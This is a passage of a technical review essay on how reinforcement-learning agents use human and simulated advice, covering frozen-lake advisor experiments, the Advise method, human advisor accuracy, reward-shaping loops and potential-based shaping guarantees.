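Chance could also account for the whole difference. Across all 30 runs, the unadvised agent reached the goal about 20,950 times and the advised agent about 15,710 times. A single run can contribute up to 10,000, so the gap of about 5,240 is about the difference between one run finding the goal halfway through training and never finding it. The levelling-off is weak evidence too, because it appears on a logarithmic chart, where even a steady rate of success looks like a flattening curve.

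The earlier study makes chance a more likely explanation. In 2024, the agent advised by the same oracle, at the same quota and uncertainty, scored 878 to the unadvised agent's 607. The weakest advised agent that year had a human advisor with a 5% quota at u = 0.8, and it averaged 629, barely above the unadvised agent. In the second set of experiments, the agent with that human advisor averaged 1,109, comfortably ahead of the unadvised agent. If weak advice did lasting damage in a particular setting, the damage should have appeared in that setting both times.

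### Two advisors who each know part of the lake

The experiments with pairs of advisors come closer to real partial knowledge. Each of the two researchers gave advice from an assigned corner of the map, and the program used the distance formula to set the uncertainty, u, of each remark. Opposite corners are 22 steps apart, so a remark about a tile three steps from the advisor's corner had u = 0.14.

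In the sequential arrangement, one advisor stood at the start and the other at the goal. In the parallel arrangement, they stood in the other two corners, on either side of the route. The sequential advisors covered successive stretches of the route, but the name is slightly misleading because both gave all their advice before training began.

| Arrangement | 10% quota each, 2026 | 5% quota each, 2026 | 10% quota each, 2024 | 5% quota each, 2024 |
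|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and goal | 8,078 | 5,037 | 7,552 | 5,544 |
| Either side | 5,429 | 4,131 | 4,925 | 2,868 |

Advisors at the start and the goal did better than advisors at the sides in all four comparisons. The geometry explains much of the difference. On any shortest route, the agent is k steps from the start after k moves, and 22 − k steps from the goal. The nearer advisor's uncertainty therefore begins at 0, rises to 0.5 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, averaging about 0.24. The side advisors both have u = 0.5 on every tile of the diagonal from start to goal, including the start and the goal. A side advisor's uncertainty is lower only where the route bends towards its corner. On the 22-move route with the eight risky tiles, the nearer side advisor's uncertainty averages about 0.38.

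The early part of the route matters most, because every episode passes through it. Dagenais and David suggest that an advisor at the start keeps the agent out of the first holes, so early episodes last longer and the agent explores further before it falls. For example, a warning from an advisor at the start would lower an untrained agent's chance of stepping into the hole on the left edge, three tiles below the start, from 0.25 to about 0.05. The same warning from an advisor in the bottom left corner, eight steps away, would lower it only to about 0.13.

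The side advisors' one advantage was that their agents visited more of the map in the 2024 study. With a 10% quota each, these advisors' agents explored as many tiles as agents advised by the fully certain oracle that scored everything. Agents advised from the start and the goal had firmer preferences on the tiles they visited, which brings reward when the map and goal are fixed. Wider exploration could be more useful if the goal might move later, but neither study tested this.

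It is harder to say how much two partial advisors lose compared with one complete advisor. David and Dagenais liken the pair that scored 8,078 to the 20% oracle at u = 0, but that oracle scored 9,915. The single advisor with the closest average was the fully certain human with a 5% quota, who scored 8,051 with about seven remarks. The pair gave about 28 between them. On this comparison, splitting the knowledge between two people and discounting it by distance cancelled the benefit of about 21 extra remarks.

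The simulation of partial knowledge was also incomplete, because the single human advisor was one of the same two researchers, so at least one of them had seen the whole map. In 2024, they represented ignorance by leaving out distant tiles and using the formula to weaken the advice they did give. They also note that advisors tend to save a limited quota of advice for the tiles they are surest about. Real experts may do the same, but only if they know the limits of their knowledge.

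### Do even uncertain opinions help?

Dagenais and David report as their main finding that even uncertain opinions improve the agent's performance. The evidence for this is good up to an uncertainty of u = 0.4. In both studies, every advised agent at those levels averaged well over twice as many goals as the unadvised agent, and the 2025 paper reports that all the differences in its experiment were statistically significant.

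The 2025 paper is inconsistent about advice above that level. Dagenais and David report that the differences between advised and unadvised agents "become statistically insignificant" at u = 0.6 and above, but they also conclude that advice brings a significant improvement "even at moderate-to-high uncertainty".

The first statement cannot be right for two of the settings if it refers to an ordinary t-test on the 30 totals. Every total lies between 0 and 10,000, which limits how widely the runs can be scattered around a given average. Even with the widest possible scatter, the oracle's 5,094 at u = 0.6 with the full quota would be more than four standard errors above 698, and the human's 3,489 with a 10% quota would be almost three standard errors above it. Both differences would pass the usual significance test. The two smaller quotas at u = 0.6 could fail it, as could every setting at u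 = 0.8.

So moderately uncertain advice does seem to help when there is enough of it. At u = 0.8, only the general direction of the results suggests a small benefit, with seven of the eight single-advisor averages in the two studies above their study's unadvised average. However, the four comparisons in each study use the same unadvised runs, so one or two lucky runs among those would shift all four together.

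The averages can also differ greatly between experiments. The oracle with the full quota at u = 0.6 scored 2,752 in 2024 and 5,094 in the second set. In the second set, the human with a 5% quota even did slightly better at u = 0.6 than at u = 0.4. Small differences between neighbouring cells of the table are therefore weak evidence.

### A weak agent to compare with

With advice that one human gave with certainty, the agent reached the goal about fourteen times as often as it did without advice. The ratio is high in large part because the unadvised agent did so badly, reaching the goal in only 7% of episodes. A run's total reward cannot exceed 10,000, so three successful runs out of 30 could have produced all of the unadvised agent's rewards.

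The comparison was more lopsided than the researchers intended. They tuned the learning settings to favour the unadvised agent, and in 2024 they chose a map on which it behaved appropriately after 5,000 episodes in manual trials. If it had done so in most of the 30 runs, it would have averaged thousands of goals instead of 607.

A lake this size is close to the limit for simple learners. Pierré, in *Frozenlake benchmark*, trained a Q-learning agent on maps of increasing size with about a tenth of the tiles as holes. The agent needed about 300 episodes to settle on a policy on a 7×7 map, 800 on a 9×9 map and 1,800 on an 11×11 map. It had difficulty with larger maps or more holes. The lake in the advice experiments is larger than Pierré's largest and has twice the share of holes.

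Advice helps less when the agent can learn well without it. If an unadvised agent settles on a good policy after 1,800 episodes, perfect advice could add at most roughly 1,800 goals over 10,000 episodes. On the 12×12 lake, it could have added up to about 9,300. The learning methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much the gain depends on the choice of problem.

The agent might also have achieved some of the gain without an advisor. Pierré suggests that a better exploration method could overcome the difficulty on large maps. Another option is to penalize falling into holes, which a designer can do without knowing where the holes are. David and Dagenais left out such a penalty so that a helpful reward scheme would not inflate their results. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also removed the unadvised agent's most frequent source of information. Neither study compares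 the advised agent with an unadvised one that has a penalty or a better exploration method, which would be a stronger baseline.

### Hesitant advisors who were right

The oracle at u = 0.8 gave the same scores as the oracle at u = 0, and every hole it named was a hole. But its agent treated each warning as if it had only a 58% chance of being right. The fall from 9,915 goals to 524 therefore came from discounting good advice. A person who is truly unsure would also get some tiles wrong, and the experiments don't measure the effect of those mistakes.

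The distance formula also weakened advice about faraway tiles without making it less accurate. In practice, a distant advisor might give wrong advice, for example because they are using an outdated map.

The choice of advisors probably helped too. The advisors were the two researchers who had designed the method, so they knew how a score becomes a probability. Dagenais and David acknowledge that such an advisor might learn to use the scores to steer the agent, and they set scoring rules to limit this. An outside expert who knew the lake just as well but didn't know the program might choose less useful tiles.

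It is also uncertain how far the results carry over to other problems. Each study published figures for only one map and one learning method. In 2024, the researchers tried other layouts by hand and saw the same trends but did not report the numbers.

In 2024, the scoring rules allowed advisors to give −2 only to real holes. No advisor could give that score to the tile above the goal, the one tile that every successful route on that map must cross.

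## What happens when the advisor is wrong?

The hesitant advisors in David and Dagenais's lake experiments were right, so we can learn little from those experiments about how much following bad advice harms an agent's performance. To measure that harm, experimenters need an advisor whose mistakes they can count.

### Advise, a method that expects mistakes

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced Advise, the method mentioned earlier that starts from the advisor's assumed accuracy. After the agent makes a move, the advisor may label it "right" or "wrong". The method assumes that each label is correct with a fixed probability C, the advice accuracy, independently of the others.

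Let Δ be the number of "right" labels a move has received in a given state, minus the number of "wrong" ones. Before any labels arrive, the move is as likely to be a best move as not. If it is a best move, each "right" label had probability C and each "wrong" label had probability 1 − C. If it isn't, the two probabilities swap. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

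P(best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Equivalently, each "right" label multiplies the odds that the move is best by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount. At C = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so a move with Δ = 2 has odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. At C = 0.5 the multiplier is 1, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels the advisor gives. Below 0.5, a "right" label lowers the odds, so an agent could still learn from an advisor it knew to be usually wrong.

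Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals matters, so two approvals and no disapprovals have the same effect as twelve approvals and ten disapprovals. A person who saw the 12–10 split would suspect that the advisor was guessing, because an advisor who is right four times in five would rarely split so evenly. Advise can't account for this because C is fixed in advance. Griffith and colleagues left estimating C during learning to later work.

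Their experiments use a version of the formula for states with only one best move, where a label on one move also changes the probabilities of the others. Suppose the agent is on the tile to the left of the goal, C is 0.8, and the only labels are two approvals for "right". The advice alone then gives "right" a probability of 0.84 and each of the other three moves about 0.05.

The agent also estimates from its own rewards how likely each move is to be best. It does this with Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value instead of a single number. Advise multiplies the two sets of probabilities, move by move, and rescales the result:

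π ∝ π_R × π_F

Here π_R comes from rewards and π_F from the advisor's labels. Two approvals at C = 0.8 multiply a move's odds against each alternative by 16. If the agent's own experience favours a different move by 100 to 1, the approvals reduce that ratio to about 6 to 1, and the agent still usually makes the move it has found to be better. So as long as C is about right, mistaken labels can slow the agent down but won't permanently override its experience.

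### Assuming the wrong accuracy

Suppose the agent assumes C = 0.9 but the advisor is right only 60% of the time. With Δ = 2, the agent calculates a probability of 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.69. The gap in the odds widens with each approval. At Δ = 5, the agent puts the odds at 59,049 to 1, while the correct odds are about 8 to 1. If those approvals were mistaken, the agent's own experience would have to favour another move by more than 59,049 to 1 before the agent preferred it.

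Griffith and colleagues tested wrong assumptions about the advisor's accuracy on small versions of *Pac-Man* (a 5×5 grid) and *Frogger* (a 4×4 grid). A program acting as the advisor labelled half of the agent's moves, and 80% of its labels were right. When the agent assumed that only 55% were right (C = 0.55), it learned about as slowly as an unadvised agent because it gave the labels almost no weight. When it assumed that all of them were right (C = 1.0), it learned faster than when it assumed the true value of 0.8.

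That looks odd after the calculation above. A likely reason is that the agent received many labels for the same moves, with independent errors. If each label is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, so an agent that treats the majority as infallible seldom goes wrong and wastes little time on alternatives. If each label is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a poor policy, especially when labels are rare, but they still recommend erring slightly on the high side.

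The method needs the advisor's errors to be independent, and I expect that assumption to fail more often with people. Griffith and colleagues assume that the advisor knows the right answer and that noise garbles some labels on the way to the agent. An advisor who sincerely believes that a safe tile is a hole will give the same wrong label on every visit, and Advise, like belief constraint fusion, treats each repeat as new information. Even a correct value of C doesn't prevent this. If the advisor is right about 80% of the states and never changes their mind, the agent becomes nearly certain of the wrong verdict in the other 20%.

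The researchers also compared Advise with three methods that turn a label into a number: reward shaping; action biasing, which adds the number to a move's Q-value when the agent chooses a move; and control sharing, which sometimes picks the move with the best feedback. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than one without advice, and each cell gives the score for *Pac-Man* and then for *Frogger*.

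| Method | Every move labelled, 100% right | Half of moves labelled, 80% right | Every move labelled, 55% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.13, 0.22 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Action biasing | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.09 | −0.33, 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34, 0.07 | −0.18, 0.01 | −2.87, −0.32 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.05 | −0.47, 0.00 |

(The published table swaps the settings printed above two of its columns. The last column here follows the paper's text and charts.)

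When the advice was nearly worthless, Advise did not hurt performance, while control sharing hurt it badly. But Advise was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept the parameters the researchers had tuned for perfect advice. At C = 0.55 each label multiplies the odds by only 1.2, so Advise gave its advisor's labels little weight. The last column is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing an advisor's accuracy than for any other feature of the method. Griffith and colleagues reply that they could not have set the other methods' parameters from C alone, because those parameters also depend on the size of the task.

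All of these advisors were programs, a limitation that *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also points out. Zhang and colleagues report that a later study validated Advise with human trainers.

### How much bad advice an obedient agent can take

An agent that always follows advice has less protection when the advice is wrong. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) studied such an agent in a simulation of a robot wiping a table. The robot had to clean both halves of the table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way in between. It received a reward of 1 for finishing, −1 for a mistake that ended the attempt, such as reaching for the cup while still holding the sponge, and −0.01 for every other move. An advisor, itself a trained program, told the robot which move to make next a quarter of the time.

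When the advisor was right 80% of the time, the robot learned about as well as it did alone. When the advisor was right 95% of the time, the robot learned about as well as it did with perfect advice.

The length of the task helps to explain this. Under the simulation's rules, the shortest solution takes 13 moves. Suppose a robot that already knows the solution obeys every piece of advice. If it receives advice on a quarter of its moves and that advice is 80% accurate, it has a 5% chance of a wrong instruction on each move and about a 49% chance of at least one during the attempt. At 95% accuracy, the chance of at least one falls to about 15%. A wrong instruction often ends the attempt with a penalty, and the robot loses its progress.

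When the advisor was 75% accurate, rewards tended to fall slightly as advice became more frequent. In Advise, extra labels help to cancel out one another's errors, but the obedient robot acts on each instruction as it comes, so each extra instruction can cause another mistake.

Cruz and colleagues also varied what they call obedience, the share of advice that the robot follows, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). When the advice was perfect, following just a quarter of it still gave much better results than learning alone. Robots given poor advice did better when they followed a quarter of it than when they followed all of it. But the robot ignores good and bad advice at the same rate, so the advice it follows is no more accurate than the advice it receives.

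The 80% figure isn't a general threshold, because advice of the same accuracy helped the agents in *Pac-Man* and *Frogger*, which weighed it against their own experience. An agent could probably also tolerate more wrong advice in a task where mistakes are harmless.

The same study found that the best performer was not the best advisor. One candidate advisor, a "specialist", had almost always taken the shorter of two routes through the task and earned an average of 0.11 per attempt during its own training. A "polymath" that had explored both routes about equally averaged slightly below 0, yet robots advised by the polymath learned faster and ended up with more reward. The specialist had never visited some of the states, so it had no useful advice for beginners that reached them. A single figure for advice accuracy hides this problem because beginners spend much of their time in states that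 an expert avoids.

### How accurate people are

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of real advisors. They had 20 university students with no experience of machine learning train an agent on *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the hill, so it has to rock to build up speed. The best policy is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The researchers explained the solution to every student beforehand.

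*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact figures from a trial in which ten students suggested the agent's next move, left or right, and ten others agreed or disagreed with its last move. Each student had half a second per step to press a key, though they could adjust that time, and they could stop whenever they liked.

| | Suggesting moves | Judging moves |
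|---|---|---|
| Advice accuracy | 94.9% | 48.5% |
| Share of steps with advice | 47.3% | 26.9% |

The students who judged moves were no more accurate than chance. An agent using Advise with an accurate C would have given their judgments no weight, but one that assumed C = 0.8 would have learned from noise.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that delay caused the errors. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, since both groups had heard the solution. If a student presses "left" slightly too late, the suggestion applies to the next step, where "left" is usually still correct. But an untrained agent changes its move almost at random from step to step, so a late "agree" can easily apply to a different move from the one the student meant. The errors fit this explanation. Students who suggested moves made most of their mistakes in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while the errors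 of those who judged moves had no obvious pattern. The accuracy of the advice an agent receives therefore depends on the controls as well as on what the advisor knows.

Suggesting moves did not seem to tire people more quickly. The students who did so gave advice on more than twice as many steps as the others, and most people in both groups were content with the time they had spent. The difference in accuracy is beyond reasonable doubt, but the evidence on effort is weaker. Bignold and colleagues set their threshold for statistical significance at p = 0.1146, exactly the p-value of one of the results they call significant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference in the number of steps advised is still significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not (p = 0.11).

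The students who judged moves also tended to approve, with 66% of their verdicts positive on average. Advise uses a single C, which is poorly suited to this imbalance. If people speak up mostly when they like a move, their silence is mild criticism, which Advise ignores.

According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Krening and Feigh found that agents trained with suggested actions needed less training time and performed better than those trained with critique, and that people preferred giving suggestions.

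An accuracy of 95% is probably close to the best one can expect, since the students had a simple task and knew the answer. In the table-wiping simulation, advice that accurate worked nearly as well as perfect advice. But it was not good enough when Bignold and colleagues simulated advisors with the students' accuracy and had the agent store each suggestion and obey it on every later visit to the same state. The agent learned quickly at first, but wrong suggestions accumulated until the car could no longer build enough speed to leave the valley. In a similar run where the agent relied less on stored advice over time, it learned the task even though about 13 of the roughly 255 suggestions it received would have been wrong. The damage from a given error rate thus depends heavily on how long the agent keeps following each wrong suggestion.

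In the same experiments, an agent stored the verdicts of a simulated judge with 48.5% accuracy and relied on them less over time. It still learned faster than an unadvised agent. Fading reliance explains why the bad verdicts did no lasting harm, but I don't see why it would make them helpful.

Human advice can also help when the agent receives very little of it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (Moreira, Rivas and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from images to sort objects by colour and shape. Before training began, the arm made 1,000 moves to collect examples, and a human advisor chose the last 100. The advised robot completed the task earlier and made fewer mistakes than one that chose all 1,000 moves at random. Any errors by the advisor were short-lived because the robot recorded the real reward for each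 move and chose its own moves after the advice ended.

### A correct rule that made learning worse

Advice can do harm even when the recommended move is always right. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo et al., 2025) trained an agent on a simplified version of the Atari game *Kangaroo*, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby at the top. With all the threats removed, the agent could learn a near-optimal policy without advice. The researchers then gave it a rule in advance, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, by raising the Q-value of that action. The agent began to climb down ladders so that it could climb up them again.

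A rule that favours climbing can make the agent go up and down a ladder repeatedly. Suppose the agent is on the platform at the top, walking on towards the baby is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Climbing from the top rung to the platform is then worth 0.9, and stepping back down to that rung is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent walks on. If the rule adds 0.3 to the value of climbing, climbing from the rung is worth 1.2 and stepping down is worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent turns back. If the program keeps adding the 0.3, each trip down and up raises the estimates further, until stepping down appears to be worth about 1.42.

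The rule was right that going up beat going down on a ladder. The mistake was converting that ranking of two moves into an amount of value, which then spread to states the rule didn't mention. If the program had only made the agent more likely to climb when it was on a ladder, as policy shaping does, the agent would have gained nothing by going back down. A reward for visiting "good" tiles on the frozen lake creates the same kind of loop, which shows that whether advice helps depends on more than its accuracy.

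General rules also fail in the same places each time. In a version of the game with an enemy at the top of one ladder, "go up" might be right on most ladders but always wrong on that one, and those mistakes would never average out as random errors do.

The evidence from *Kangaroo* is thin. Golivand and colleagues describe the loop in words, and they measured the damage by checking the trained agent against three rules that GPT-5, a language model, had written for the game. Agents with no advice, with only the ladder rule or with only reward shaping satisfied all three, so the measure detected no harm from the ladder rule alone. The agent with both the ladder rule and reward shaping satisfied two.

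Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested a way to stop such a bonus from spreading. A person watches a robot and takes over when it needs help, and the robot receives a bonus for each move the person makes. If that bonus spread backwards, the robot could learn to get into trouble so that it would be corrected and receive the bonus. The program therefore keeps two sets of value estimates. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choice of move, while the other counts only real rewards and is used for every estimate of future reward. On the ladder, climbing would still get its extra 0.3, but stepping down would stay at 0.81. In simulations, the method worked about equally well over a fifty-fold range of bonuses. When the researchers merged the two sets of estimates, the robot's success rate fell as the bonus grew.

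### Human mistakes and simulated ones

Q-OIL's design came from a study of how people correct robots. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 of the participants' corrective moves with those of a well-trained reference program. People tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and seldom in response to a single bad move. Their corrections were worse than both the reference program's moves and the moves people made when demonstrating the task from the start.

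Some of that gap may reflect disagreement rather than error. The corrections often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually settled on, such as grasping an object from the other side. Both strategies succeeded about 70–80% of the time. A sound correction could score poorly against the reference program's values because it belongs to a different plan.

Treating the corrections as hints, as Q-OIL does, worked better than copying them. Four people trained simulated robots on two tasks with six learning methods, and Q-OIL outperformed the others, including one that imitates each correction. On a physical robot arm, its success rate was 10–50% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, though one person gave all the corrections in that test.

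The study also shows that the choice of simulated advisor can change which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the six methods with several kinds of simulated person. Simulated people who stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the real participants. Those who reacted to individual bad moves, or who stepped in at random, matched the human ranking less well. This result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because there were only six methods to rank and the simulated person was tuned on human data.

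*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of methods for learning from human preferences that were published between 2012 and 2024. The review found that fewer than half had been tested with anyone other than their authors. In the paper's own trial with eight participants, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings.

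People who compare examples of behaviour seem to have moderate error rates. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts who judged simulated robots by a stated criterion got 12.8% of their preferences wrong when they compared two examples at a time, and 10.8% when they used an interface for comparing groups.

Without a stated criterion, it is harder to say who is wrong. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) reports that the researchers' hand labels for a simulated agent's paths disagreed with those of a simulated advisor 30% of the time. The simulated advisor rejected any path that ended just outside the target region, while the researchers often accepted such paths as close enough.

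## Can an agent use advice without being bound by its errors?

Experiments can measure the harm from particular bad advisors, but a new advisor may be worse than any tested. A proof can cover every possible advisor, provided its assumptions hold. Some proofs guarantee that bad advice cannot change which policy is best. Others show that the reward an agent loses while learning stays below some limit.

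### Extra rewards that cancel out

The loops that extra rewards can create on the frozen lake also appeared in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short row of positions with the goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 in total and a step back gives −1. If later rewards count as much as early ones, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough collects more reward than it would by reaching the goal.

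The remedy is to charge the agent for going back as much as it received for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for each move:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. The agent still gains 2 for a step forward but now loses 4 for a step back, so it loses 2 on the round trip, as it did before the designer added anything.

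The same cancellation happens on the small frozen lake. Suppose the agent is in the third row and second column, three moves from the goal, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An advisor gives the agent's tile and the next two tiles on its path potentials of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the goal has a potential of 0.

| Move | Extra reward | Discounted to the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
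| Down | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.108 |
| Right, onto the goal | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.81 × −0.8 = −0.648 |
| Total | | −0.5 |

The total is minus the potential of the first tile. If A, B and C are the three tiles and G is the goal, the sum is

[γΦ(B) − Φ(A)] + [γ²Φ(C) − γΦ(B)] + [γ³Φ(G) − γ²Φ(C)] = γ³Φ(G) − Φ(A)

The potentials of B and C cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, and Φ(G) is 0. The total is still −0.5 if the agent steps back and forth between A and B first, walks straight into the hole above A, or wanders for ever.

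Since every route from a state changes the total by the same amount, the value of each move in that state falls by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same constant from all four moves cannot change which of them is best. Klassen notes that the equation holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original one, could change the best policy in some environment unless the designer knows more about how that environment works.

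*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the theorem's conditions. In the theorem's basic form, the potential must stay fixed during learning. For tasks split into episodes, the usual rule is that every state that ends an episode must have a potential of 0.

That last condition is awkward for an advisor on the lake, because holes end the episode just as the goal does. Giving a hole a potential of −1 would amount to a real penalty for falling in, which on slippery ice could make staying put better than attempting the crossing. So the advisor can't safely mark a hole through the hole's own potential. The designer could lower the potentials of the tiles around it, but this would discourage the agent from going near the hole without singling out the move into it.

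### Why a bad potential still costs time

The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how long the agent takes to find it. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with this kind of extra reward behaves exactly like one that gets no extra reward but starts with Φ(s) in its table for every move in state s. The result holds for the usual ways of choosing a move, which depend only on the differences between the moves' values.

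Good potentials help because they give the agent something to learn from before its first success. If the table starts at the potentials above, a move from B to C immediately raises the estimate for that move, and a move from B back to A lowers it. The ideal potential is the state's true value under the best policy, but an advisor who knew that value would already have solved the task. Ng and colleagues used a rough guess in one of their tests, a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

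Suppose an advisor wrongly gives C, the tile to the left of the goal, a potential of −0.5 and every other tile 0. The first time the agent moves down from B to C, its estimate for that move drops below 0, while the estimates for the other three moves on B stay at 0. An agent that moves at random 10% of the time will then choose "down" on only 2.5% of its visits to B. Without the advice, it would have no reason to prefer any move and would choose "down" on 25% of visits. The estimates start to recover after the first success, but the bad advice makes that success much harder to reach.

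Mistaken praise does less damage than mistaken criticism. If the advisor gives the dead end in the top right corner a potential of 0.5, the agent goes there, finds no reward, and lowers its estimate with each visit. If the advisor criticizes a good tile, the agent tends to avoid it and so may not learn that the criticism was wrong. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that, in tasks with a goal to find, the time to the first success can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are too low. It grows only polynomially if they are too high and moves have predictable results.

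Changes that are harmless in theory can matter when a neural network replaces the table. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding the same constant to all the potentials made shaping more effective.

### Arbitrary advice and a flawed proof

People usually give advice about moves, which is hard to translate into potentials. Suppose an expert wants to encourage a certain move in two neighbouring states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, the extra reward for going from one state to the other is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect.

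In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the program find the potentials itself. The expert states a reward for each move. While the agent learns the task, the program learns a second table, Φ(s, a), from the negative of the expert's rewards and uses its latest entries as potentials. They argued that if this table started at 0, the expert's rewards could not change which policy was best.

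The test was a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the expert approved of every move right or down. An agent that received this approval as a plain bonus got worse over time because it found a loop. With the new method, the agent avoided the loop and learned faster than it did without advice.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) identified an error in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof. The proof adds up the extra rewards from the first step of learning, where the leftover term is −Φ₀(s, a), the starting value, which is 0. But the agent chooses moves throughout learning. At a later time t, the leftover term is −Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer 0 and differs between moves in the same state, so it can change their ranking.

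Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that, for a fixed policy, the extra reward equals the expert's reward on average once the second table has settled. This is the method's aim, but an agent that receives the expert's reward in full has no protection from bad advice.

The 2015 experiments used only good advice, so they could not reveal the problem. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2×2 grid where the expert rewarded each move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the best policy, even when they increased its initial exploration. They corrected the method by adding the current Φₜ(s, a) back whenever the agent chose a move. The corrected agent found the best policy despite the bad expert, but it learned more slowly with a good expert than with none.

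The slowdown occurs because the correction uses the current value of Φ, while the agent's estimate may reflect an older one. Suppose the estimate for an approved move includes a bonus of 0.5 from when Φ was −0.5, and Φ has since fallen to −0.8. Adding −0.8 makes the move look 0.3 worse than it is, so the correction penalises the moves the expert recommended. Even with perfect timing, the correction would cancel the bonus exactly, leaving no advice to guide the agent.

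Behboudian and colleagues therefore stopped disguising advice as reward. Their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps one table for real rewards and a separate one for advice. The agent chooses the move with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

PIES still learns Φ from the negative of the expert's rewards, so subtracting Φ favours the recommended moves. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent chooses moves using only its estimates of real reward. As long as it keeps exploring enough to correct those estimates, the advice cannot affect the policy it eventually learns. PIES found the best policy with the bad expert and learned faster with the good one.

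The guarantee is sound but modest, since an agent that eventually ignores its advisor will eventually recover from bad advice. Deciding how long the agent should listen is harder. In the 2×2 grid, the researchers chose C = 5 for the bad expert and C = 50 for the good one, which requires knowing which is which. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, that an agent with a fixed schedule may waste samples on bad advice or give up good advice too early.

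An agent can also use arbitrary bonuses safely if every bonus is deducted before the episode ends. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that does this, designed for bonuses that reward curiosity. The deduction grows with the delay to offset discounting, so at γ = 0.9 a bonus of 0.1 requires a deduction of 0.11 one move later. No policy can then gain from collecting bonuses.

### Predictions that may be wrong

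An agent that eventually recovers from bad advice may still lose a lot of reward first, so a limit on regret is useful. *Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?* (Golowich and Moitra, 2021) derives one for an agent that starts with a predicted value Q̃(s, a) for every move in every state. The predictions might come from a simulator or an earlier version of the task, and the agent does not know which are right.

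Without predictions, the best possible guarantee on regret grows roughly in proportion to √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of moves. It depends on S and A because the agent may have to try every action in every state. Accurate predictions should reduce regret, but it is not enough for most of them to be accurate. Golowich and Moitra show this using a problem with a single state, where one action gives an average reward of 1 and all the others give slightly less, 1 − Δ. If the prediction for every action is 1 − Δ, only the prediction for the best action is wrong, but the agent still has to search through all the actions to find it. If the single wrong prediction is for an inferior action instead, regret can be lower by a factor of about A.

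They therefore require the predictions to be a "distillation" of the true values. In its exact form, the condition is that the prediction for the best action a* in each state must not be too low:

Q̃(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a*)

Here Q is the true value when the agent acts optimally afterwards. The approximate form requires at least one nearly optimal action whose predicted value is at most slightly too low. This condition has the same asymmetry as with potentials. An advisor who overrates a dead end on the lake can still satisfy it, but one who underrates the only safe move towards the goal violates it.

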